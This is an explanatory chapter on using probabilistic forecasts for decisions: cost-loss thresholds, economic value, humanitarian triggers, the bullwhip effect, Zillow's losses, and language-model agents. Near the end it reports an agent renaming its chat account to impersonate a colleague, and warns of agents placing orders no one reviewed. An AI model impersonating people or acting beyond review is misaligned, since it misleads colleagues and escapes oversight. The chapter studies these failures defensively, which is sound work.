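The next table uses a slightly worse forecasting system than the one whose season cost 400,000. At the 10% threshold, its alerts let the crew stop the same 8 floods, but it sends 20 false alarms instead of 12. The crew again follows every alert. If a reviewer overruled some alerts, the totals would change.

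| Policy | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Cost for the season | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Close above 10% | 8 | 20 | 2 | 480,000 | 0.58 |
| Close above 30% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 600,000 | 0.44 |
| Close above 2% | 9 | 45 | 1 | 640,000 | 0.40 |
| Never close | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Always close | 10 | 190 | 0 | 2,000,000 | −1.11 |

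A threshold of 10% is the cheapest. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 10% adds 18 closures, which cost 180,000 and stop three more floods, worth 300,000. Lowering it again to 2% adds 26 closures, which cost 260,000 and stop one more flood, worth 100,000. Floods came on 17% of the days added by the first change, often enough to justify the closures, but on only 4% of the days added by the second.

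At the 10% threshold, 8 of the 28 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of 29%. This is higher than 10% because the threshold is the lowest risk that triggers an alert, and most alerts come on days with a higher risk. An operator concerned about the 20 false alarms might raise the threshold to 30%. Half of the alerts would then be right, but the change would cost the town 120,000 a season.

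### How much of the possible saving a forecast delivers

The last column of the table shows relative economic value, which is the saving from a forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one:

value = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with perfect foresight)

The cost without a forecast is the cost of the cheaper fixed policy, which here is never closing the barrier. For the 10% threshold, the value is (1,000,000 − 480,000) / (1,000,000 − 100,000) = 0.58. A value of 0 means the forecast saves nothing, and a negative value means the town would do better to ignore it.

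A town can also calculate the cost from published error rates. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives the formula used to judge forecasts of icy roads. With a cost-loss ratio *α*, a base rate *s*, a hit rate *H* (the share of events that had an alert) and a false alarm rate *F* (the share of days without an event that had one), the average daily cost as a fraction of *L* is

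*α*[*Hs* + *F*(1 − *s*)] + *s*(1 − *H*)

The bracketed term is the share of days on which the town acts, and the last term is the share of days with a missed event. At the barrier, *H* is 0.8 and *F* is 20/190, which gives 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.024. Multiplying this by 100,000 and by 200 days gives 480,000 again.

The same forecast has a different value for each user. Suppose a shopkeeper in the town can move stock upstairs for 50 to save goods worth 1,000. The cost-loss ratio is 5%, and the alerts from the 10% threshold have a value of 0.69. If halting production costs a factory half as much as the loss it would avoid, its ratio is 50%, and it gains nothing at any of the three thresholds. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) points out that the value always peaks for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Always acting and never acting cost that user the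 same, so neither policy is much good and a forecast can add the most.

Probability forecasts are useful to more people than yes-or-no forecasts because each user can choose the threshold at which to act. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single AI forecast with an ensemble (a set of forecasts). For unusually warm conditions one day ahead at weather stations, the single forecast had value only for users with cost-loss ratios between 6% and 56%, while the ensemble had value between 1% and 71%. The barrier's ratio of 10% falls within both ranges, but a user who can prevent a loss by spending 2% of its amount would benefit only from the ensemble.

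Published values are often too optimistic, because the evaluators choose the best threshold for each user after seeing the results. The road-icing study does this and calls the result potential value, to distinguish it from the value of a threshold fixed in advance. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses the same method for six-hour forecasts of heavy rain. At the barrier, the potential value is 0.58, but a town that had committed to a 2% threshold before the season would have got 0.40. If the best threshold in past data is far from the cost-loss ratio, the probabilities are probably miscalibrated. For example, if a system doubles every probability, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 10% needs a threshold of 20%.

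*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) cites a proof that if users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a forecast's overall value to them equals its Brier skill score, the improvement in its Brier score over stating the base rate every day. The town has one barrier, with a cost-loss ratio of 10%, so it should judge a forecast by its value at that ratio rather than by an average that includes users whose protection costs 90% of the loss.

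### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers use a closely related measure called net benefit. With *n* patients and a treatment threshold *t*, it is

net benefit = hits/*n* − (false alarms/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The last factor converts false alarms into an equivalent number of hits. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out one useful one. The barrier's threshold is also 10%, so its net benefit is 8/200 − (20/200)/9, or about 0.029 per day. Over 200 days this comes to 5.8, so the season was as good as one in which the town stopped 5.8 floods with no false alarms. Each flood stopped saves 90,000 after paying for the closure, so 5.8 save about 520,000, the same saving as before. Dividing the net benefit by the base rate of 0.05 gives the relative economic value, 0.58. This shortcut works when never acting is better than always acting.

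Doctors can seldom quantify the harm of a missed illness or a needless treatment, as *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* acknowledges. But they can judge how much worse one error is than the other. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The threshold for doing the procedure is then a cancer probability of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

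For the barrier, the cost of a miss in this formula is 90,000. A miss costs the town 100,000, but the right decision would still have cost 10,000 for the closure, so the town is only 90,000 worse off. A false alarm costs 10,000, so the ratio is nine to one and the threshold is 10%, as before. Using the full 100,000 would wrongly give a ratio of ten to one and a threshold of 1/11.

Patients and clinicians can reasonably have different thresholds, as *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes. Researchers therefore plot a decision curve, which shows a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, and compare it with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. A model is useful at a given threshold only if it has a higher net benefit than both alternatives. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning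 Classifiers*, which covers screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%.

Treating every flagged patient is better than treating no one only when the alerts' positive predictive value exceeds the threshold. Wong and colleagues found that the current version of Epic's sepsis model had positive predictive values of 13% to 26% at four health systems. If staff gave every flagged patient a treatment that was worthwhile only above a 20% risk, the treatment would do more harm than good at the lower end of that range and some good at the upper end. If staff responded only with a nurse's visit, which is worthwhile at a much lower risk, the alerts could be useful at all four.

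### Waiting for a better forecast

So far the town has had to close now or not at all. Often it can wait for the next forecast, which will usually be more accurate but leave less time to act. Suppose the flood risk is 20%, closing now costs 10,000 and always works, and closing late costs 15,000 because the crew works overtime and ships have to turn back. If the town waits until it is certain whether the flood is coming, it will need to close on only one in five such days.

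| Choice at 20% risk | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the gates open | 0.2 × 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Close now | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wait, if late closing always works | 0.2 × 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Wait, if late closing fails four times in ten | 0.2 × (15,000 + 0.4 × 100,000) | 11,000 |

Waiting is cheaper if late closing fails less than 35% of the time. The option to wait also raises the threshold for closing immediately. If late closing fails one time in ten, waiting costs an average of 25,000 per flood, so closing now is better only when the flood risk exceeds 40%. The 10% threshold applies to the last forecast before the crew's deadline.

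In practice the later forecast won't be certain either. Suppose it has a one-third chance of raising today's 20% to 60% and otherwise lowers it to zero. The town would then close late on some days when no flood was coming, and waiting is worthwhile only if late closing fails less than 25% of the time. If the new forecast could only be 18% or 22%, the town would close either way, so waiting would add 5,000 to the bill without changing the decision.

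A cheap preparatory step can be better than either closing or waiting. If putting the crew on standby costs 500 and cuts the failure rate of late closing from four in ten to one in ten, the average cost at 20% risk is 500 + 0.2 × 25,000, or 5,500. The town needs a separate, lower threshold for standby because calling in a crew costs far less than stopping the ships.

For some hazards, a confident forecast arrives only after the deadline for acting has passed. Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, call this an anticipation gap. They draw on a survey of 28 people who work on disaster forecasts and aid, and on six interviews. An agency can close the gap by acting faster, accepting a less certain forecast, or getting a better one. Thompson and Gibbins report that tropical cyclones largely had this gap until agencies learned to release aid faster, which opened a short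 window for action.

### Paying for a better forecast

A town can also buy a better forecast, and relative economic value helps it decide how much to pay. Replacing this section's system with the one from the first section would lower the cost per season from 480,000 to 400,000, so the better system is worth up to 80,000 more per season.

Language-model agents now make such purchases themselves. *Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) tested how well they do this in 1,091 cases of electricity demand in the United States and 160 of cycle hire in London. In each case, an agent set capacity for every three-hour block of a day that began one or seven days later. It could read past demand, get free plans from simple historical methods, or pay for forecasts from time-series foundation models. An optimiser turned each forecast into a capacity plan, so the agent mainly decided which forecasts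 to buy and which plan to submit.

A unit of unused capacity cost 0.3, and a unit of unmet demand cost 1 to 2 depending on the hour. Each extra unit of capacity is therefore a small cost-loss decision. When a shortage costs 1, the unit is worth adding if the chance of needing it exceeds 0.3/(0.3 + 1), or 23%. When a shortage costs 2, the threshold is 13%. The forecasts had fixed prices in credits, which Nagashima derived from their computing time, and the final score gave equal weight to the losses and the credits spent. Lower is better in every column:

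| Who chose the plan | Decision loss | Forecast credits per case | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.304 | 2,802 | 0.396 |
| Hour-of-day rule | 0.317 | 0 | 0.515 |
| Always buy Chronos-Bolt Tiny | 0.309 | 39,100 | 0.601 |
| Always buy Chronos-2 | 0.305 | 108,783 | 0.865 |
| Best local model (Gemma 4 E4B, with reasoning) | 0.365 | 1,209 | 1.046 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the loss from always buying the Chronos-2 forecast while spending 2.6% as much on forecasts. It often bought nothing, and otherwise bought only short forecasts from Chronos-Bolt Tiny, the cheapest model. The hour-of-day rule, which plans for each hour from past demand at the same hour, was hard to beat. Perfect knowledge of demand would have given a loss of 0.268, and Astra achieved about a quarter of that improvement over the rule.

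Every local model (one that runs on the user's own hardware) scored worse than the hour-of-day rule. Nagashima tested four, each with and without written reasoning. Many of their bad scores came from failing to submit a valid plan. Qwen3.6 without reasoning used up its 12 tool calls in 1,245 of the 1,251 cases. But the best local model submitted a valid plan every time and still scored twice as badly as the rule. Access to the foundation models did not significantly improve any local model's score, and it made two of the eight configurations significantly worse.

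Astra's spending also depended on its instructions. In a test on 16 cases, it spent 98.5% fewer credits when the instructions included the cost of forecasts than when they mentioned only the losses, and its losses rose by just 1.6%. If a deployer leaves costs out of the instructions, an agent will probably ignore those costs.

The credits exclude the cost of running the language model, which is the largest gap in the accounting. Paying for a large hosted model to economise on forecasts from a model as small as Chronos-2 could easily cost more than it saves. The contracts were simulated, the data covered only 16 dates, and the cycle-hire figures omit people who found no bicycle. Weighting losses and credits equally was also a choice, though Astra still came first when Nagashima rescored its decisions with losses at 25% and credits at 75%, and then the reverse. Astra ranked first again in a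 repeat run on 100 cases, but its lead over the best fixed policy was small enough to be due to chance. The results are good evidence that a strong agent can be selective about buying forecasts, but weaker evidence that using such an agent saves money.

### What the rule leaves out

The cost-loss rule minimises the average total cost, regardless of who pays it. At the barrier, shipowners might bear most of the cost of a closure, and residents on the low road most of the cost of a flood. If the shipowners decided alone, they would never close the gates, whereas the residents would close them every day. A threshold of 10% gives the lowest total cost, but the shipowners still pay for 20 false alarms a season. The town could compensate them out of its savings, but whether to do so is a separate decision that can't be based on the forecast alone.

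Loss of life is harder to include. Suppose one flood in ten kills someone. If the town values preventing a death at 1,000,000, the average loss from a flood doubles to 200,000 and the threshold falls to 5%. If it uses 5,000,000, the threshold falls to 1.7%. People disagree about such figures, and many object to using any figure, but leaving deaths out of the calculation has the same effect as setting the value at zero. The deployer should at least show the people responsible for the decision how the threshold changes with the value they choose.

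The rule also assumes that the town can act as often as it likes. Suppose an agreement with the port allows only ten closures a season. With its 10% threshold, the town would use them all up about a third of the way through the season, stop about three floods, and face a total cost of roughly 810,000. With a 30% threshold, it would spread the ten closures over the season, stop five floods and pay 600,000. When capacity is scarce, each action uses up some that might do more good later. This also applies to hospital beds, ambulances and relief funds. According to *Future Fit* (Stephens, Young and colleagues, 2026), the Honduran Red Cross's plan for migrants calls for extra steps only when it expects more arrivals than it has room to help.

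Averages also don't show how bad the worst outcomes could be. With a 2% threshold, the town pays 260,000 for extra closures to prevent one more flood, which would cause 100,000 in losses. This loses money on average, but it may be reasonable for a town that could survive one flood in a season but not two. People buy insurance for the same reason, often paying more than their average loss to avoid a catastrophe. Thompson and Gibbins find that insurers and the people they protect experience the same forecast differently. An insurer can average its errors over many events if the probabilities are right, but a community lives through one event at a time, and a good result elsewhere does not make up for deaths there.

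### Triggers and funds agreed in advance

Humanitarian agencies apply these ideas on a large scale in what they call anticipatory action. An agency agrees on a forecast trigger, a list of actions and a budget before the disaster season, so that nobody has to negotiate while a storm approaches. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund had committed $124.7 million to 25 such plans in 20 countries by November 2025, according to CERF (2025), and supplied about half of the world's pre-arranged money for anticipatory action in 2024.

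Many of the plans have two stages, much like standby and closing at the barrier. For floods on the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh, *From Inception to Impact* (2025) sets out a readiness trigger about ten days before the peak. It requires a forecast chance of more than 50% that the river's flow will pass a level it reaches about once in ten years. Agencies release the aid about five days before the peak, if the national forecast puts the water more than 0.85 m above the danger level. In July 2024 the plan reached 478,140 people. (A randomised trial tested whether the early payments helped.)

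Under the cost-loss rule, a 50% trigger is right only if acting costs half the loss it prevents. Preparations usually cost much less than that, which is a reason to set a lower threshold, but having a limited fund that must last for years is a reason to set a higher one. Cash aid differs from closing a barrier because families keep the money even if the flood never comes. A false alarm therefore costs less than the payment, though it may leave the fund with nothing for the next flood.

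In Haiti, the UN's plan for tropical cyclones sends the full budget to its agencies at the readiness trigger, up to 120 hours before landfall, but they may spend only the part meant for preparations. If the forecast does not meet the action trigger 72 hours before landfall, they must return the rest. Stephens and colleagues also describe stop mechanisms, which let an agency pause its work when a forecast weakens. Both reduce the cost of acting early on an uncertain forecast.

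The Philippine plan adds protection against missed storms. *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025), from the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, sets a trigger based on the number of houses a typhoon is predicted to destroy, using forecasts made 72 hours before landfall. If a storm does not meet the trigger but then strengthens into a super typhoon, agencies can still release the money until landfall. They used the plan in November 2025, when forecasts three days ahead put the winds of Typhoon Uwan above 185 km/h. According to the United Nations, its emergency fund responded within two minutes of the confirmed activation.

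The agencies often describe a trigger by how frequently it should activate. OCHA expects the Philippine action trigger to activate once in 3.4 years, and has set the trigger for a Central American drought plan to activate about once in three years. Funders need this figure for their budgets. The UN fund provides $6 million for the Philippine plan, so one activation in 3.4 years costs it an average of about $1.8 million a year. But a trigger could activate as often as planned and be wrong every time. One of Thompson and Gibbins's interviewees adjusted thresholds to get a chosen rate of activation, because the model's estimate of how often an event would occur was not reliable enough.

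Part of the spending doesn't depend on the forecast. A Red Cross plan for river floods in northern Cameroon, described in IFRC's *Cameroon* (2026), has a budget of 949,997 Swiss francs. Just over half goes to preparedness and to supplies stored near the river, and the other 463,363 francs are for action once the river forecast passes the trigger. The Red Cross should count all of these costs when deciding whether to have a plan, but only the costs that activation adds when choosing the threshold, since it will have paid for the preparations whether or not the plan is activated.

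Fixed triggers are fast and consistent, and an insurer can price them. Thompson and Gibbins contrast them with committees of experts, which take longer but can consider a war, an epidemic or the state of the fund. A fixed trigger can also go out of date. In South Sudan, floods have been so extensive since 2020 that a threshold based on older records would have activated the plan every year. Stephens and colleagues report that the South Sudan Red Cross now looks for an extreme rise in the flooded area above the seasonal minimum.

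All of these plans will sometimes lead to action before a disaster that never comes, which humanitarian workers call acting in vain. Thompson and Gibbins argue that false alarms are inherent in a working system, and they dislike the term "false alarm" because it suggests a fault. They say, for example, that a trigger set at 75% would be wrong a quarter of the time even with well-calibrated forecasts. That is correct if the probability rises gradually and is at 75% when action is triggered, but false alarms will be rarer if it jumps from 60% to 95% between two forecasts. They also acknowledge that false alarms and misses both reduce trust, and many of the people they surveyed had struggled to explain such cases.

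There is little data on actual false alarms. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers a simplified type of Red Cross plan introduced in 2022. By June 2025, agencies had activated five of these plans. The expected hazard arrived in Kazakhstan (a cold wave), Nigeria (floods) and Greece (a heatwave), but the floods expected in Nepal and Djibouti did not come. Two false alarms in five activations are compatible with a long-run false alarm rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

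In two of the three cases where the forecast was right, the activation came much closer to the event than planned, and the Red Cross missed chances to protect people. Late aid still helps, but if it had prevented no losses, only one of the five activations would have worked, and it would have had to prevent losses worth five times the cost of an activation for the group to break even. An agency should therefore record when each activation happened as well as whether the disaster came.

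## How a forecasting error turns into wrong actions

Under the cost-loss rule, an error in the event probability leads the crew to the wrong action only if it moves the probability across the action threshold. Some errors affect one site for one day, but others grow because a model reuses its own forecasts, a supplier reacts to a distorted order, or many sites rely on the same faulty data.

### Ten centimetres at the barrier

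Take the day when the forecast for the river's peak had a mean of 3.6 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Small errors in those two numbers have large effects:

| Error | Mean | Standard deviation | Event probability | Advice at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 m | 0.3 m | 9% | Leave open |
| Forecast 10 cm too high | 3.7 m | 0.3 m | 16% | Close |
| Forecast 10 cm too low | 3.5 m | 0.3 m | 5% | Leave open |
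| Spread understated | 3.6 m | 0.2 m | 2% | Leave open |

A gauge that has slipped on its post could cause a 10 cm error in either direction. If the forecast is too high, the town closes the gates on days when the true risk is only 5% to 10%, and each mistake costs up to 4,700 on average. If the forecast is too low, the town leaves the gates open on days when the true risk is 10% to 17%, and each mistake costs up to 7,100.

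Understating the spread didn't change the advice on this day, but it would on others. With the correct standard deviation, the town should close the gates whenever the forecast mean is above 3.62 m. With the understated value of 0.2 m, the alert does not go out until the mean reaches 3.74 m, where the true risk is almost 20%.

A bias shows up as an average error that isn't zero, but it takes time to detect. If daily errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, it takes about 36 days for a 0.1 m bias to reach twice its standard error, and longer in practice because errors on neighbouring days are similar. Comparing the gauge with a second one nearby could reveal the fault within hours. An understated spread shows up in how often the peak falls within the error bands, which here would be 73% of days instead of the intended 90%.

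A gauge can also get stuck and keep sending its last reading while the river rises. Software can catch this by checking the age of each reading and looking for exact repeats, such as six identical levels in an hour of heavy rain. It should then withhold the event probability and show the duty officer the reason, because the officer can't otherwise tell a low probability based on old data from one based on current data.

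The town can prepare for errors it hasn't found. If its forecast could be off by 10 cm, the advice might be wrong whenever the stated probability is between 5% and 17%. In that range, the town can put the crew on standby at a cost of 500 and send someone to read the level from a painted board. It can easily cancel the standby if the reading turns out to be wrong.

### Forecasts built on forecasts

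Many models forecast one step at a time. A river model, for example, predicts the water level an hour from now, then uses that prediction as if it were a gauge reading to predict the following hour. In a 24-hour forecast, an error in the first hour therefore feeds into the predictions for the next 23.

Suppose the river is 1.0 m above its normal level of 2.0 m and rising. This excess grows by 2% an hour, but the model has learned a rate of 3%. After one hour, the forecast is only 1 cm too high. After 24 hours, the true level is 2.0 + 1.02²⁴ = 3.61 m and the forecast is 2.0 + 1.03²⁴ = 4.03 m. The error is now 42 cm, which puts the forecast above the flood mark. If the river were instead falling back to normal, the error would eventually shrink, because the forecast and the true level would both approach 2.0 m.

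Feeding forecasts back into a model can also lead it to understate the uncertainty. If each hour adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 cm, the error after 24 hours has a standard deviation of 6 × √24, or 29 cm. But some software passes on only the middle value at each step and reports only the last step's spread. With a mean of 3.6 m, using a spread of 6 cm instead of 29 cm lowers the calculated event probability from 9% to practically zero.

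A test of one-hour forecasts would miss both problems, so the town should measure errors separately at each horizon. It can avoid the feedback by training a model to forecast the day's peak directly. If it keeps the step-by-step model, it should run the model many times with random errors added at every step, and restart it from real readings as soon as they arrive.

The same feedback can occur through a database. When a gauge fails, some systems fill the gap with forecast levels, and the next forecast run treats them as measurements. Marking the filled values lets the model ignore them or allow for their error.

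### Orders that swing more than sales

In supply chains, one company's forecast affects the data that the next company uses. A shop forecasts its sales and orders from a wholesaler, which forecasts the shop's orders and buys from a manufacturer. Chen, Drezner and colleagues explain in *The Bullwhip Effect* that the term came from executives at Procter & Gamble. Customers bought the company's Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders fluctuated even more.

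Chen and colleagues calculated how much of this comes from forecasting. In their model, a shop forecasts demand by averaging demand over the last *p* periods. Each period, it orders enough to bring its stock up to the forecast demand over *L* periods. *L* is the lead time, from placing an order to receiving it.

Suppose customers buy 100 packs a week, deliveries take two weeks, and the shop averages the last five weeks, so *L* is 2 and *p* is 5. One week, by chance, customers buy 150. The average rises by 10, so the target rises by 20, and the shop orders 170 packs: 150 to replace its sales and 20 to reach the new target. Five weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, and the shop orders only 80.

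In general, the order is (1 + *L*/*p*) times the latest demand, minus *L*/*p* times the demand that has just dropped out of the average. If demand is independent from week to week, this gives

variance of orders / variance of demand = (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the variance of orders is at least 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12 times the variance of demand, and the standard deviation is at least 1.46 times as large. These are minimums because many shops also adjust their safety stock to recent forecast errors, which adds variation.

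The effect builds up from one company to the next. With the same delivery time and averaging period at every stage, the variance of orders relative to customer demand is:

| Stage | Each company sees only the orders it receives | Every company sees customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Manufacturer | 9.53 | 6.28 |

Sharing sales data reduces the amplification but doesn't remove it, because every company still reacts to chance changes in demand.

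The model assumes that the shop can return unwanted stock for free, although simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that the assumption matters little. Amplification is weaker if high sales in one week tend to continue into the next. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2017) extends the calculation to random delivery times, which the shop must also forecast.

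A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily make orders steadier. Exponential smoothing, which gives recent demand more weight, can be exactly as accurate as the five-week average when demand is independent over time, but it raises the variance of orders to 2.87 times that of demand. Chen and colleagues also show that a shop's orders vary more when its forecast allows for a trend that doesn't exist.

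A company can detect amplification by dividing the variance of its orders by the variance of its sales. Averaging over 20 weeks would cut the ratio to 1.22, but the shop would react more slowly to a real change. Limiting how much an order can change from week to week has the same trade-off.

### Fifty sites with one fault

Suppose a region has 50 barriers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm on any day. The average is 2.5 false alarms a day, whether or not the barriers share their faults. If the faults are independent, more than five barriers will have false alarms on about 4% of days, and all 50 practically never will on the same day. If one common fault causes every false alarm, all 50 barriers will close on about one day in 20, and there will be no false alarms on the other days. A contractor with crews for ten barriers could almost always cope with the independent faults, but not with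 50 closures at once.

Forecasting errors do more harm when many sites make them at once. If several towns all fail to predict a flood, they cannot lend each other pumps, because each town needs its own. Sites can make the same error when they rely on the same weather forecast, foundation model or software update.

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) describes how software can mistake test alerts for real ones. The US National Weather Service periodically broadcasts nationwide test messages, marked as tests. Fadurudeen's software for collecting official alerts stored them as real, and all ten tsunami cases in an early version of his dataset turned out to be tests. The weather assistant he was studying didn't check for the mark either, so one test could have reached its users across the country as a real warning.

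The average number of false alarms will not reveal a shared fault, but the spread will. The standard deviation of the daily count is 1.5 for independent faults and 10.9 for the shared one. Updating a few sites at a time limits the damage from bad software. The region could also check the common data whenever, say, ten sites send alerts at once. But a real storm would also cause many alerts, so the check must finish before the crews' deadline, and if it doesn't, the barriers should close. (When many sites act together, they can also change the outcome they were forecasting.)

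### When the best forecast is too good

Some systems forecast the results of several options and recommend the one with the best forecast. Even if the forecasts are unbiased, the best one tends to be an overestimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its forecast is too high. Suppose a relief agency compares ten projects that would each prevent losses of 100,000, and its forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 10,000. The highest of the ten forecasts will average about 115,000. The chosen project will then seem to have underperformed, even though it did as well as any of the others would have.

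The agency can detect this by comparing the errors for the options it chose with the errors for all the options it considered. It can correct this by moving each forecast towards the average of all the forecasts. It should move them about halfway if the projects really differ by as much as the typical forecast error, and all the way in this example, where the projects don't differ at all.

The effect can be stronger under what economists call adverse selection, when someone better informed makes the choice. Suppose a company makes offers for houses, and each offer is equally likely to be 20,000 too high or 20,000 too low. Owners who know what their homes are worth accept only the high offers. The company's valuations are right on average, but it overpays by 20,000 for every house it buys.

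### Testing the explanation on Zillow

Zillow, a US property website, bought homes to renovate and resell through Zillow Offers, so it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. The Real Deal (2022) put the loss on the business at about $880 million.

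Darden's business-school teaching case, *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, lists adverse selection, in which owners tend to accept offers that are too high and reject those that are too low, as one possible cause of Zillow's losses. Zillow Group (2021) disclosed on its earnings call that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer had sold to it, so selection could have been strong. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 reports a median error of 7.26% for its online valuations of homes not on the market. If its offers had been that inaccurate and only the 10% of owners with the most generous offers had accepted, Zillow would have overpaid by about 19% on average, assuming the errors followed a bell curve. Its actual offers may have been more accurate, and people also sell for other reasons, but selection could easily cause losses of the size Zillow reported.

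The timing is harder to explain by selection alone. A steady selection effect should reduce the return on homes in every quarter. But Zillow's return per home went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth, against a target of staying within two percentage points of breaking even. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the price forecasts had missed in both directions. Inman (2021) quotes him as calling the error rate "far more volatile than we thought possible". A company can correct a steady overpayment by lowering all its offers, but lowering them doesn't work if the error changes sign within six months.

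A shared error about the direction of the housing market therefore seems more likely to be the main cause. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, reports that Bank of America's analysts examined more than 300 of Zillow's homes and found that the company had vastly overpaid in some cities. That pattern suggests errors about local markets, though the strength of selection could also differ between cities.

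Selection by owners may have made the market error more expensive. If the forecasts for a whole city are too high, the company offers too much and more owners accept, so it buys the most homes when it overpays the most. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. But Zillow was also expanding deliberately, and a shortage of renovation workers slowed its sales, so these numbers don't show whether selection mattered. A better test would check whether homes whose owners refused an offer later sold for more, relative to Zillow's offers, than the homes it bought, as they should have if selection was important.

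The size of the loss also depended on how much Zillow had bought. Zillow Group (2021) reported that its inventory grew from $0.49 billion to $3.76 billion in nine months. The write-down was about 7.5% of what that inventory had cost, and the same percentage at the start of the year would have been about $37 million. A cap on the number of homes it held would have limited the loss whatever caused the error. Zillow Group later reported that its fourth-quarter inventory losses were lower than it had forecast.

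### Agents that edit forecasts and place orders

A language-model agent can spoil a sound forecast by adding information that the forecast already includes. Suppose the river model accounts for tomorrow's release from the upstream dam, but the agent reads the dam operator's notice and adds 0.4 m for the same release. The forecast mean rises from 3.6 to 4.0 m and the event probability from 9% to 50%.

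The agent that Liao and colleagues built for ticket sales cannot overwrite the original forecast, so its operators can always undo an edit. The software also rejects changes to past data and edits outside the forecast period. These checks do not limit the size of an edit, so a deployer should add such a limit. At the barrier, even a 10 cm edit can reverse the advice, so the duty officer should see the original and edited forecasts whenever an edit moves the event probability across the threshold.

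The deployer should also score both the edited and unedited forecasts once the outcome is known. Liao and colleagues do this, and their agent stores the lessons for later forecasts. Over the 23 days of their Spring Festival test, which included ordinary days, the agent's error averaged 22%, compared with 131% for the unedited forecast. But a lesson drawn from one unusual holiday could mislead the agent at the next, so the deployer should check the stored lessons too.

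Broad tool permissions can turn a forecasting error into a purchase. If a town's agent forecasts a need for 40,000 sandbags instead of 4,000, a person reading the forecast may spot the mistake. But if the agent can also place orders, the supplier may load the trucks before anyone reads the forecast. A spending limit would block the order, and holding orders for an hour would leave time to cancel.

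Restarting an agent from a saved state may not undo what it has done. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that a restored agent can repeat a payment. Ordinary software prevents duplicates by attaching a fixed identifier to each request, but a restored agent writes the request again, perhaps differently, so it may not match the original. A purchasing system should therefore check for an existing order before it accepts another.

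Agents also reuse their own early mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to annotate 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. The original mistake came a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Returning the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 runs. In the others, the fault often lay in a plan that the agents would have followed again.

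These percentages probably make agents look worse at correcting themselves than they are, because the sample excluded runs in which an agent fixed an early mistake and succeeded. The tasks were also mostly general questions rather than forecasts. Still, a forecasting agent that picks the wrong river gauge at the start could produce a recommendation that is consistent but entirely wrong. The deployer can reduce this risk by having separate software fetch the original readings again just before any action with serious consequences.

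### Full weather-warning chains

If errors build up from step to step, agents should do worse on a complete warning than on separate tasks. Ni and colleagues' SIREN tests allow this comparison. All nine agents had lower overall scores on the full chains when they used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for both. The best agent's scores were:

| Step | Separate tasks | Full chain |
|---|---|---|
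| Identify the hazard | 0.534 | 0.342 |
| Predict where and when | 0.269 | 0.167 |
| Estimate the damage | 0.485 | 0.275 |
| Choose the response | 0.411 | 0.731 |
| Overall | 0.410 | 0.379 |

The step scores don't fit a simple build-up of errors. Identifying the hazard comes first, so no earlier mistake could have lowered that score, but it fell by more than a third. Choosing the response comes last, so its score should have fallen most, but it rose, as it did for all nine agents. There were only 24 chains, and they probably contained a different mix of questions, with harder ones at the start and easier ones at the end.

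Ni and colleagues interpret the positive correlations between steps as confirmation that performance on one step affects performance on the next. But a difficult storm could lower the score on every step even if no error passed between them. A clearer test would be to give the agent the correct answers to the first three steps and measure how much its choice of response improved. A deployer could run the same test on its own system to find which step to fix.

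### Calm answers during a live warning

An agent can also give wrong advice because it never received the data it needed. Fadurudeen's study began in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash-flood warning. A version of his weather assistant without access to official alerts told him that none were active, although two were.

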